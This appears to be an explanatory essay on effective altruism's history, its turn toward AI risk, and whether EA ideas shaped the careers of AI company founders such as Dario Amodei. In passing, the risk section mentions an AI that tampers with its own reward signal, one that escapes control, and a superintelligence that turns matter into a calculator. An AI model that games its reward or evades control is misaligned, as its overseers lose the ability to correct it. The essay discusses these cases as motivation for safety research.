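# Effective altruism and the founders and leaders of AI companies: early influence or later adoption

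## What effective altruism is and how it came to care about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is both the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money or career, and the movement that people in Britain and the United States built on that idea from about 2007. The movement first focused on global poverty. Within a decade, its largest grantmaker had made advanced artificial intelligence a priority. Today, a number of the people who founded, funded or lead frontier AI companies (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) are connected to the movement through a pledge, a past job, a friend or an investor.

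It is harder to establish whether EA influenced these people's decisions. EA ideas may have reached some of them early and changed what they did, while others may have adopted the ideas after making their big decisions. Some older belief or temperament may also have led the same person to both EA and a career in AI, in which case neither caused the other. Much of the argument depends on who believed what in which year, so it matters when the movement itself developed.

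### Seven lives or eleven

GiveWell, an American nonprofit, researches charities and estimates how much it costs each one to save a life. Its list *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the average cost per life saved at $5,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, and $3,500 for Helen Keller Intl's program of vitamin A supplements for small children. At those rates, a donation of $38,500 saves about seven lives if spent on nets and about eleven if spent on vitamin A. An effective altruist sees the four extra lives as a strong reason to choose vitamin A and gives very little weight to a personal connection to either charity. In effective altruist thinking, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), gratitude to the hospital that treated a parent is a distraction or, worse, a waste of money.

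GiveWell (2021) explains why its estimate is $5,500 per life saved when a net costs about $6. Most people who sleep under a net would not have died of malaria without one. Nets tear, mosquitoes develop resistance to the insecticide, some households don't use the nets, and another funder might have paid for them anyway. GiveWell adjusts for all of this, and its estimates vary widely by location. In March 2020 it made two grants for the same malaria medicine, at an estimated $2,000 per life saved in Burkina Faso and $8,000 in Chad. The estimates differed largely because malaria killed more people in Burkina Faso. This fourfold difference within one charity's programme is larger than the difference between nets and vitamin A, so the comparison of seven against eleven is rough. GiveWell calls its estimates "often highly uncertain".

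GiveWell bases its arithmetic on the question of what a donation makes happen that would not have happened without it. Other parts of EA ask the same question about jobs and whole fields of work.

The moral premise is older than these organisations. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do it, however far away the sufferer is. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) counts Singer among EA's "intellectual godfathers". Singer is a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce. Many effective altruists lean towards utilitarianism, though the movement doesn't require it.

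### How the movement got its institutions and its name

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell as a full-time project. Two years later the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord resolved to give away a large part of his income. He launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with his wife, Bernadette Young, and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill. Its members sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public but not legally binding promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Giving What We Can's *Our history* records 64 members within a year and $21 million in promised donations.

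MacAskill and Benjamin Todd then started 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation named after the rough number of working hours in a career. The entry *80,000 Hours* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates the organisation to July 2011. Its early advice strongly emphasised earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid job to donate more. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried became the best-known example. From about 2015, the organisation put more emphasis on research, advocacy and policy work.

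By the autumn of 2011 the two Oxford groups wanted to form one legal charity but had no good word for what they were. People who lived this way were usually called "super-hardcore do-gooders", mostly as a joke. The groups voted on a long list of names, which included the words "rational", "optimal" and "benetarian", and in early December 2011 they chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill's chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism* says seventeen people were involved. They meant the name for a legal entity that they did not expect the public to see.

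The name "effective altruism" caught on slowly. In March 2012, Jeff Kaufman was still weighing eight labels in the blog post *A Name for a Movement?* and leaned toward "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". In February 2013, Kaufman added a note saying that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

No movement called effective altruism existed in 2008 or 2010, so a company founder who truthfully reports never having heard the phrase before 2012 may still have known the ideas. Singer's essay was nearly forty years old at the time of the vote, and GiveWell had been publishing its research for four years. The phrase had also appeared earlier. In January 2003 a contributor called Anand wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Anand recommended working toward the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence,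 over donating to an AIDS foundation. The page does not seem to have led to a movement.

The large sums came through Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partners chose the name in 2014, and the project became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, mainly because it now worked with many donors but outsiders still took it for an arm of Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

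### From malaria nets to machine intelligence

Donors can compare problems as well as charities, and EA grantmakers do so using three criteria. Coefficient Giving (2025) defines them as importance, or scale (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money could achieve). Lead poisoning, for example, causes around a million deaths a year, similar to malaria or tuberculosis. Yet until recently philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. The problem was also tractable. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels there fell by roughly 30%.

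Concern for the future comes from the criterion of importance, though none of the criteria mentions the future explicitly. The argument is that if a child's life counts the same in Chad as in Oxford, it should also count the same in the year 2500 as it does now, and far more people may be yet to come than are alive today. This leads to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Thorstad and Barrett, 2025) defines it in nearly those terms and includes critics as well as supporters. Greaves and MacAskill have also defended a stronger version, which Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* explains as the view that an action's impact on the far future is the most important thing about it.

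Most attempts to influence the year 2500 would presumably fade out long before then. Extinction would not. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, supplied the term for this kind of danger: an existential risk is one where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A year later Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, did the sum. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could run for one billion, then adding a single percentage point to the chance of getting there is worth

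$$0.01 \times 10^{9} = 10^{7}$$

years of it, or ten million. Speeding up progress by a few decades comes nowhere near that. For a utilitarian who counts future people in full, the rule of conduct shrinks to "Minimize existential risk!" The premise about future people carries most of the weight, though. Bostrom allowed that someone who cares only about present people, and expects them to live ordinary lifespans, should rank extinction as a very large disaster in the same range as poverty and disease.

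AI was one of these risks from the start, but it was not at the top of the list. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by likelihood. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a simulation that gets shut down third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth. Bostrom's example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and kills the person who asked by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

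EA's largest grantmaker reached AI by going back to the three criteria. On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. The concern was "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, then made the case one criterion at a time:

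- **Importance.** Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, with catastrophe possible if someone misused it or it escaped control. The likelihood of a catastrophic accident did not seem high overall, but the stakes made up for that.
- **Neglectedness.** Many people worked on AI and few on its dangers. Most of the organisations that did work on the dangers had connections to EA.
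- **Tractability.** This had been the sticking point, since the technology might be more than a century away and early work could be useless. Conversations about technical problems that researchers could already study changed Karnofsky's mind. One was the case of a system that learns to maximise a reward signal and ends up tampering with the signal.

That argument depends little on longtermism. A one-in-ten chance of upheaval within 20 years is a risk to people who are already alive, so a reader could accept most of the argument without caring about the distant future. A person's worry about AI is therefore weak evidence that they are a longtermist, and even weaker evidence that they are an effective altruist.

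The weakest part of the case for funding work on AI risk is the lack of feedback. Researchers can compare malaria deaths with and without nets, but they can't count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on this funding, treats the problem as peculiar to the field because some of the feared events may only occur in the future, so funders learn little about whether their strategies work. Karnofsky was skeptical of AI risk for years. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls first encountering the idea in 2007 and guessing that experts had good reasons for their lack of concern. It looked like "a strange preoccupation of the EA community". After getting to know AI researchers, Karnofsky decided that no field of experts had seriously examined the question. Karnofsky describes this change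 of mind as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's move into AI, where its funding dates from 2015.

Work on poverty continued alongside work on AI. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, over twice what it committed in 2025. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, said in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its new effort into artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most mental work.

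### Two circles that got there first

Other people had been thinking about superhuman AI for years before any EA organisation existed. Among them were transhumanists, who believe that technology, including AI, can help people overcome human limits such as disease and ageing. According to *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (Crary, 2026), a critical account of EA, Bostrom joined the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, as a graduate student. He then co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. In 2005 the writer James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy*.

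The rationalist community has related origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, but soon came to see its safety as the central problem. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a website that drew readers interested in sound reasoning and the danger of AI. Many of them later joined EA, but many did not, and many people who give a tenth of their income to malaria charities have never read LessWrong. Still, the institute could sound like EA very early on. *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper (Gleiberman, 2023), quotes its 2002 appeal to donors: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?"

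Gleiberman concludes from such overlaps that EA is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", with poverty relief as the cover. This has some support on the Oxford side, where Ord wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006, three years before Giving What We Can. But it fits GiveWell badly, because GiveWell's own co-founder took nearly nine years to be won over, which is unlikely if the organisation was a front. The claim that transhumanism came first is better supported than the claim that EA was a disguise for it. Someone who worried about AI in 2000 or 2005 may have got the worry from transhumanists, Yudkowsky, science fiction or working on AI, but not from the EA movement, which didn't exist yet.

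### The companies and their founders

The founding dates of the main frontier AI companies fall on both sides of the December 2011 vote.

| Company | Founded | Founders | Time from the vote on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind (Google bought it in 2014) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | About 1 year before |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | 4 years after |
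| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and other former OpenAI staff | About 9 years after |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and others | About 11 years after |

DeepMind was founded before the effective altruism movement had its name, so the movement under that name cannot have led the founders to start the company, although they could have encountered transhumanist or rationalist ideas. The other three companies were founded later, so effective altruism could have influenced their founders, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

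### Four ways of holding EA views

People who call an executive an effective altruist can mean different things. Some may mean that the executive believes one should compare ways of doing good, count strangers equally and act on the result. Someone can do this without any contact with the movement, as Singer's readers could in 1972. Others may mean that the executive has signed a giving pledge. A pledge has a date and costs the signatory money, but it implies nothing about AI, since all the money can go to malaria nets. Others may mean that the executive has worked in an EA organisation. The years of employment are easy to check, but the motives are harder to establish because people also take jobs for the salary. Finally, some executives simply call themselves effective altruists.

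People often fit some of these four descriptions but not others. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell four years before the name "effective altruism" existed, and wrote in September 2016, "I identify as part of this community". In between, Karnofsky gave very little weight to the views of one part of that community, with AI as a leading example. In 2012, Karnofsky shared the basic ideas and ran one of the main organisations, but rejected the belief about AI that outsiders now most associate with EA. The label is the easiest of the four to drop, because a person can disown it in one sentence in an interview and go on giving and reasoning exactly as before.

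## How to tell influence from later justification

Joan Pell, an invented physicist, leaves a university post in 2016 for a job at an AI company. In 2021 she tells a magazine that effective altruism led her there. Even if she means it, three different histories could have led her to say so.

The early influence hypothesis is that Pell met EA ideas before she decided to take the job, for instance through Singer's essay, and changed her plans because of them. The late adoption hypothesis is that she took the job because it was interesting and well paid, and picked up the ideas from colleagues afterwards. The common cause hypothesis is that something older led her to both the job and the ideas. For example, she may have believed since she was fifteen that machines would one day outthink people. That belief could draw her to an AI company and also to a movement that worries about AI, and she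 would have taken the job even if the movement had never existed.

Post hoc rationalisation means explaining a choice, often sincerely, by a reason that did not produce it. Someone who credits EA for a choice they made before adopting EA is rationalising, as is someone who credits EA for a choice that a teenage belief had already settled.

Each hypothesis applies to a particular decision, and one person makes several. A researcher could join an AI laboratory in 2013 out of interest in the subject, come to EA in 2017, and start a company in 2020 because of EA. Later adoption would then be true of the decision to join the laboratory, and early influence would be true of the decision to start the company. Influence also varies in degree. EA might have no effect on whether someone works on AI but a large effect on where they work.

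| Evidence about Pell | Early influence | Late adoption | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA ideas in her writing before 2016 | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| EA reasons in her letters while she was deciding | Likely | Unlikely | Possible, but older reasons are more likely |
| Sacrifices on EA grounds | Can start before the job | Start after the job | Can start before the job |
| Similar physicists who never met EA | Fewer join AI companies | Join about as often | Join about as often, if they share the older belief |
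| The same Pell in a world without EA | Stays in physics | Takes the job | Takes the job |

### Dates and memories

The date that matters is when Pell first encountered EA ideas, whatever they were called at the time. If that was in 2018, they can't explain why she joined the company in 2016. Contact before 2016 would show much less, because she could have read Singer in 2010, agreed with him completely and still taken the job for the salary.

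Such dates often come from interviews, and people can be very bad at remembering what they used to think. The psychologists Goethals and Reckman showed this in a 1973 experiment, which *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes in detail. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. To each group they added a fourth student, who was secretly working for them and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing turned against it.

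Goethals and Reckman then asked all the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers against the original forms. Students who had not taken part in the discussion remembered accurately. On average, the converted students remembered having opposed busing all along. They even recalled stronger opposition than the students who had opposed it from the start. Nobody reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

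This happened within weeks, on a question the students had answered in writing. An executive who says in 2023 "I always thought this way" about a choice made in 2014 may be right, but someone who adopted the view after 2014 could say the same thing just as honestly.

Sociologists of religion often face this problem because they have little evidence except the convert's own story. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) draws on the year and a half Snow spent among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. Converts rebuilt their biographies by dropping some parts of the past and giving others a new meaning. One man had thought he needed no belongings to be happy, but after converting he said he had been miserable in those years without seeing it. A married couple who had thought themselves happy now saw barriers and illusions between them. Some converts exaggerated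 or made things up, but Snow and Machalek do not consider this fraud, because they think converts are bringing the past into line with what they now believe to be true.

Converts explain their conversion from the viewpoint it gave them, which makes its causes hard to study. McKinnon's *The sociology of conversion narratives* uses this point against the most cited sociological model of conversion, which Lofland and Stark built in 1965 from a study of the Unification Church. Their model begins with a person who feels unusual tension and tends to look for religious solutions. But a story needs a problem near the beginning and a main character whose early life makes the ending believable. Converts would therefore mention tension and early religious searching whether or not they had experienced more of either than their neighbours. Snow and Phillips's *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* also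 found parts of the model questionable, given research on how people explain their actions.

EA is not a religion, and Lofland and Stark doubted that their model applied to people who take up widely held views. Some religious converts also describe no break between an old life and a new one. But McKinnon argues that everybody revises their life story more or less continuously, and that religious converts just do it more sharply. People who leave a faith tell a different story from those who stay, and McKinnon does not treat either as truer. A founder who has fallen out with EA may therefore play down an influence that was real.

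Documents written at the time of a decision, such as a job application, an email to a friend or a dated blog post, are usually better evidence than later accounts because a later change of mind cannot alter them. But they can still be biased, because people choose what to keep and what to publish. For example, a biographer is more likely to see a founder's flattering email from 2015 than an embarrassing one.

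### Reasons given at the time

Suppose a letter from 2016 turns up in which Pell tells a friend that she is joining the company to reduce existential risk. Because she wrote it at the time, we no longer have to worry that she misremembered her reasons. But she may have shaped her explanation for her friend, and she may not have known why she was joining.

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1940 that the motives people state depend on their audience. *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (Mills, 2011, in Russian translation) treats motives as justifications that people offer for themselves and attribute to others, rather than as signs of an inner impulse. In Mills's account, each social setting has its own vocabulary of acceptable motives, and these vocabularies compete and replace one another over time. In an office where colleagues discuss existential risk over lunch,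 an employee can acceptably say they took the job to reduce that risk. The same employee might give an investor a reason about the size of the market.

Even if Mills is right, stated reasons have some value as evidence. A justification can guide conduct, since people avoid doing things they could not explain to their friends. But his argument suggests considering who heard the reason. A reason counts for more if Pell gave it to people who disliked it, or kept giving it as she moved between audiences. Campbell's reply, *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991), supports giving some weight to such consistency. Campbell objects that Mills tied vocabularies of motive too closely to social positions and missed their connection with a person's character.

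A letter written before a decision avoids the problem of hindsight, but its writer may still have chosen reasons to suit the reader, which is the problem Mills described. Murphy (2004), in *Anticipatory Accounts*, studied reasons given before acting because researchers who followed Mills had looked almost entirely at explanations given afterwards.

Nisbett and Wilson open their article with questions such as "Why did you take that job?" and argue that people often cannot tell. They argue that people asked for their reasons report the causes they judge plausible, rather than finding the actual cause through introspection.

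In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but no one gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

Two of the other experiments are closer to the question about Pell. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word association task. Pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" doubled the frequency of related answers, such as the detergent Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect, but these reports often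 didn't match the actual effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of students who did was as high as 244% of the estimated number actually influenced. Surveys that ask people whether EA affected their careers could likewise overstate or understate its influence.

In the other experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. The students who saw the cold version disliked the man, and because of that they found his accent and appearance irritating. They insisted that his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. A late adopter who says "I took the job because of my beliefs", when the beliefs came from the job, would be reversing cause and effect in a similar way.

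If people work out their own motives from what seems plausible, outsiders should be able to guess those motives about as well. Nisbett and Wilson found some evidence for this. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had read the extract without the passage predicted nearly the same pattern of effects. On this evidence, Pell's explanation of her career might be little better than a well-informed stranger's guess. Agreement between a journalist and a founder that EA caused a career in AI safety is also weak confirmation, because both may simply find that explanation plausible.

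Nisbett and Wilson themselves raised several good objections to taking this too far. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. The hidden factor may also have been only one of several causes, in which case people could have been right to name another as more important. Critics later reanalysed a follow-up experiment by Nisbett and Bellows with statistics they considered more appropriate, and found clear evidence that people had access to their own mental processes. The critics thought it more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they have it.

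Nisbett and Wilson argue that people accurately report why they did something when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Months of reading about AI risk before changing jobs would be both, so a person whom EA influenced has a fair chance of saying so correctly. But people also credit plausible influences that had no effect, as they did with the crib passage. They are more likely to overlook causes that do not sound like reasons, such as a recruiter who happened to call in a bad week.

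Group averages cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to detect errors by individuals. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

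Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned later. Most explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. But some participants still gave traces of their real reasons, which fitted only the face they had originally chosen. They praised a smile, for example, when the woman in the photograph in front of them was not smiling.

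In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented this work as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's, which they considered famous but neglected as a research programme. Some of the same researchers later produced something like the reverse effect. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and the rejection changed their later preferences.

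The 13% figure should not be applied to founders, because choosing a face takes seconds and has no consequences, while a career change can take months and the person usually discusses it with others who would notice if the story changed. But a founder can still give a confident, detailed and sincere explanation that is false, and readers can't tell this from its tone.

### Cost and comparison

Actions are harder to fake than explanations, especially when they involve a sacrifice. If Pell had given away a tenth of a modest university salary from 2012, it would be difficult to argue that she first took up EA in 2018. Taking a job at a frontier AI company is much weaker evidence of EA influence, because the good pay and interesting work may be reason enough to take it. Choices that fit EA but go against self-interest, such as turning down money or leaving a good position, are more useful evidence.

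Even a real sacrifice, if someone makes it after joining an AI company, shows only that their belief in its mission is strong now, not that the belief caused the move. Experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views, show that conduct can create belief. In the standard version, students write an essay against their own opinion. Those who believe they chose freely tend to move towards what they wrote, while those who had to write it, or were paid a lot, keep their old opinion. Nisbett and Wilson describe a version by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which the students who had changed their opinion reported that they had already held the new one a week earlier. Somebody who freely joins an AI company could come to believe in its mission in much the same way, and then make large sacrifices for it.

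To find out whether beliefs generally cause career choices, researchers would need to record people's beliefs early and then see what they do. The sociologist Stephen Vaisey did something like this in *Motivation and justification* (2009), using the National Study of Youth and Religion, which interviewed the same young Americans in more than one wave. The teenagers chose how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. The options were to do what would make them happy, what would get them ahead, what a respected adult advised, or what God or scripture told them. Their choice strongly predicted their behaviour at the later wave, even though they could not state clear principles of moral judgment when interviewers asked them to.

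Vaisey suggests that people have a "practical" form of moral thinking, which guides conduct, and a "discursive" one, which they use to talk about it. They use the practical form to recognise an answer on a list and the discursive form to compose one for an interviewer. People may therefore explain their morals badly and still act on them, so a founder's clumsy or shifting account of EA does not prove that the ideas had no effect. This is a partial answer to Mills and to Nisbett and Wilson.

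The two waves establish the order of events, but they do not rule out a common cause. A religious upbringing, for instance, could lead a teenager both to choose the answer about God and to behave differently two years later. Researchers can adjust for a common cause only if somebody measured it. The sociologists Jerolmack and Khan, who place Vaisey's article among attempts to link sentiments with acts, argue more broadly that research based on people's accounts regularly disregards the gap between what people say and what they do. They think ethnographers take that gap more seriously because they watch people act. The criticism partly applies here, since the teenagers also reported their own behaviour.

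How narrowly a researcher defines the belief also matters. In *On the Other Side of Values*, Martin finds a "deep incoherence" in research on values, because sociologists describe values in theory as abstract, shared principles but then support the theory with concrete data. The belief that "reducing the chance that AI causes human extinction is the best use of my career" would predict something much more specific than "wanting to help people," which fits nursing as well as AI research and could hardly predict either.

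A similar study of AI company leaders would have to start before they were leaders. Researchers could question several thousand physics and computer science students about EA, AI and money, then follow up fifteen years later. Very few would have founded a frontier company, so researchers would learn more about employees than about founders. The most informative comparison would be between students who expected powerful AI equally strongly, some of whom then encountered EA and some of whom never did. If both groups went into AI equally often, that would favour a common cause over EA influence. Comparing EA members with everyone else would be less informative, because people who join EA may already have differed from the others.

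For one person, the question is whether Pell would have taken the job if she had never encountered EA. GiveWell asks the same kind of question about donations. Nobody can observe the answer, but some facts bear on it. If she had applied to two AI laboratories before she first read about EA, she was probably already heading into AI. If she had just accepted a permanent physics post and gave it up a month after an EA conference, the case for influence is much stronger. EA could also have changed her career without changing her mind, if the job existed only because an EA donor paid for it. That would be a real effect, but a different one from persuading her.

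### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine such evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a probability. When new evidence appears, one multiplies that probability by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

$$P(H_i \mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

All the numbers here are invented, like Pell. Early influence, late adoption and common cause each start at one third. Then somebody finds an essay from before her AI career in which she defends EA ideas. Such a document has a probability of 0.8 under early influence and 0.8 under common cause, because on both hypotheses she could easily have held the ideas by then. Under late adoption it has a probability of only 0.1. The equal starting points cancel out, so early influence now has a probability of

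$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.1+0.8} \approx 47\%.$$

Early influence and common cause each get 47%, and late adoption falls to 6%. The essay nearly rules out late adoption but doesn't help distinguish the other two. A biographer who concluded from it that EA led Pell into AI would overlook the equally likely explanation that something else led Pell to both.

The next piece of evidence is a 2016 letter in which Pell gives EA reasons for taking the job. The probability of such a letter is 0.6 under early influence, 0.1 under late adoption and 0.2 under common cause. The first figure is well below 1 because people do not always write down their reasons. The third is low because, under common cause, Pell would more likely have written about her old fascination with thinking machines. Multiplying again gives 0.48, 0.01 and 0.16, which rescale to about 74%, 2% and 25%.

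If a thorough search finds no such letter, the probabilities of its absence (0.4, 0.9 and 0.8) apply, and the products become 0.32, 0.09 and 0.64.

| Evidence so far | Early influence | Late adoption | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Essay from before the career | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Essay, and a letter giving EA reasons | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Essay, but no such letter | 30% | 9% | 61% |

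(Some rows miss 100% because of rounding.)

The starting probabilities matter less than the quality of the search. A sceptic who starts by giving late adoption 60%, and the other two hypotheses 20% each, still ends at about 72% for early influence after seeing both the essay and the letter. But suppose half of all such letters are lost or private, so a search would miss them. Failing to find one then leaves early influence at 41% and common cause at 52%, which is much less decisive than 30% against 61%. The multiplication also assumes that, under each hypothesis, finding the essay doesn't change the probability of finding the letter, which is doubtful for someone who writes everything down.

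The weakest estimate is the 0.2, which assumes that a person whose career really came from an older belief would seldom give EA as the reason. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that she might do so quite often, because EA would be a plausible reason that came easily to mind. If the estimate were 0.5, the probability of early influence given both the essay and the letter would be only 54%, against 45% for common cause.

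## Dario Amodei: moral views that came before an AI career

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020. He took his first job in AI in November 2014, at the Chinese search company Baidu. Three people had already written about his moral views or his giving, Amodei himself in 2010 and two acquaintances in 2013, so their accounts could not have been attempts to explain a career in AI.

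These documents are good evidence of when he held the views, but weaker evidence of how they affected his decisions. People might credit EA with five of those decisions: giving money away, leaving theoretical physics for biology, leaving biology for AI, taking up AI safety, and later founding a company around it. The evidence for EA influence varies a lot between them.

### A donor before there was a movement

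The earliest episode comes from Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell analyst. Sinick (2013), in *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism*, recalls that Amodei introduced him to utilitarianism when they were in high school. Amodei, born in 1983, was on the US Physics Olympiad team in 2000, according to the encyclopaedia article *Dario Amodei*, so the conversation probably took place around then, before GiveWell existed.

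Sinick was recalling events from more than a decade earlier in an essay about how he came to EA, and the need for a starting point may have shaped his account. But people probably remember who explained a theory to them more easily than how strongly they once believed it. Sinick also had little reason in 2013 to flatter Amodei, a friend whom hardly anyone outside biophysics had heard of. The bigger limitation is that Amodei could have introduced him to utilitarianism without being a utilitarian himself.

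In March 2003, as a student at the California Institute of Technology, Amodei complained in the student newspaper that most students opposed the coming Iraq war in principle but would not "give one millisecond of their time", Big Technology reported in a 2025 profile. Singer had made a similar complaint about famine, though nothing suggests that Amodei had read him.

Amodei began donating to organisations in the developing world in 2006 and found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog, according to his own account from 2010. His sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said he found GiveWell in "2007 or 2008", in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). She also remembered that the two of them gave "small amounts" as students, though her brother gave $10,000 in one year.

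GiveWell started in 2007 and Giving What We Can in 2009, so neither can have prompted Amodei to start giving. GiveWell did change where his money went, since he called it the most useful resource he had found. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, and grief may have contributed to the donations, especially since Amodei favoured health charities, but this is only a guess based on the dates. His giving has continued, and Fore (2026) reported a much larger pledge in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*.

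### How he chose VillageReach

In June 2010 Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton, explained his latest donation in a post on GiveWell's blog, *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*. He had narrowed the choice to two health charities with GiveWell's top rating. VillageReach improved the logistics of vaccinating children, and Stop TB gave governments money to treat tuberculosis.

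GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant death for about $545, and that Stop TB averted a death, usually an adult's, for $150 to $750. Amodei thought an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, because adults have deeper experiences and deeper connections with other people. For $10,000, the estimates imply

$$\text{VillageReach: } \frac{10{,}000}{545} \approx 18 \text{ infant deaths averted}$$

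$$\text{Stop TB: } \frac{10{,}000}{750} \approx 13 \;\text{ to }\; \frac{10{,}000}{150} \approx 67 \text{ adult deaths averted}$$

With Amodei's weights, the Stop TB figure is worth between 27 and 200 infant deaths. He estimated that Stop TB was two to three times better than VillageReach overall, but he gave everything to VillageReach.

His main reason was execution. He assumed that complicated projects go wrong by default, so he wanted a short chain of steps that he could check. He asked whether the vaccines reached the clinics, whether they stayed effective on the way, and whether anybody gave them to children, and did so safely. He also asked whether more money would buy more vaccines and whether anyone measured the results. VillageReach tracked deliveries by phone, helped keep the refrigerators powered and compared changes in vaccination rates with controls. It had no systematic check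 that staff gave the vaccines correctly, which he counted as a gap. Stop TB handed its drugs to governments, and he doubted that he could even list all the steps that followed.

Amodei thought VillageReach's better execution roughly cancelled out Stop TB's better numbers. He broke the tie by treating the donation as a vote on what charities should be like. VillageReach was small enough for GiveWell's donors to transform its finances, and other charities might notice that careful work brought in money. According to Big Technology, Amodei now talks about a "race to the top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. The reasoning is similar, but that doesn't prove that the first idea led to the second, fifteen years later.

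Amodei hoped to save 20 children with the money he would have spent on a new car. GiveWell's current estimates of the cost of saving a life through its top charities are six to ten times higher than $545. The programmes differ, but these estimates support his distrust of the headline number more than his hope of saving 20 children.

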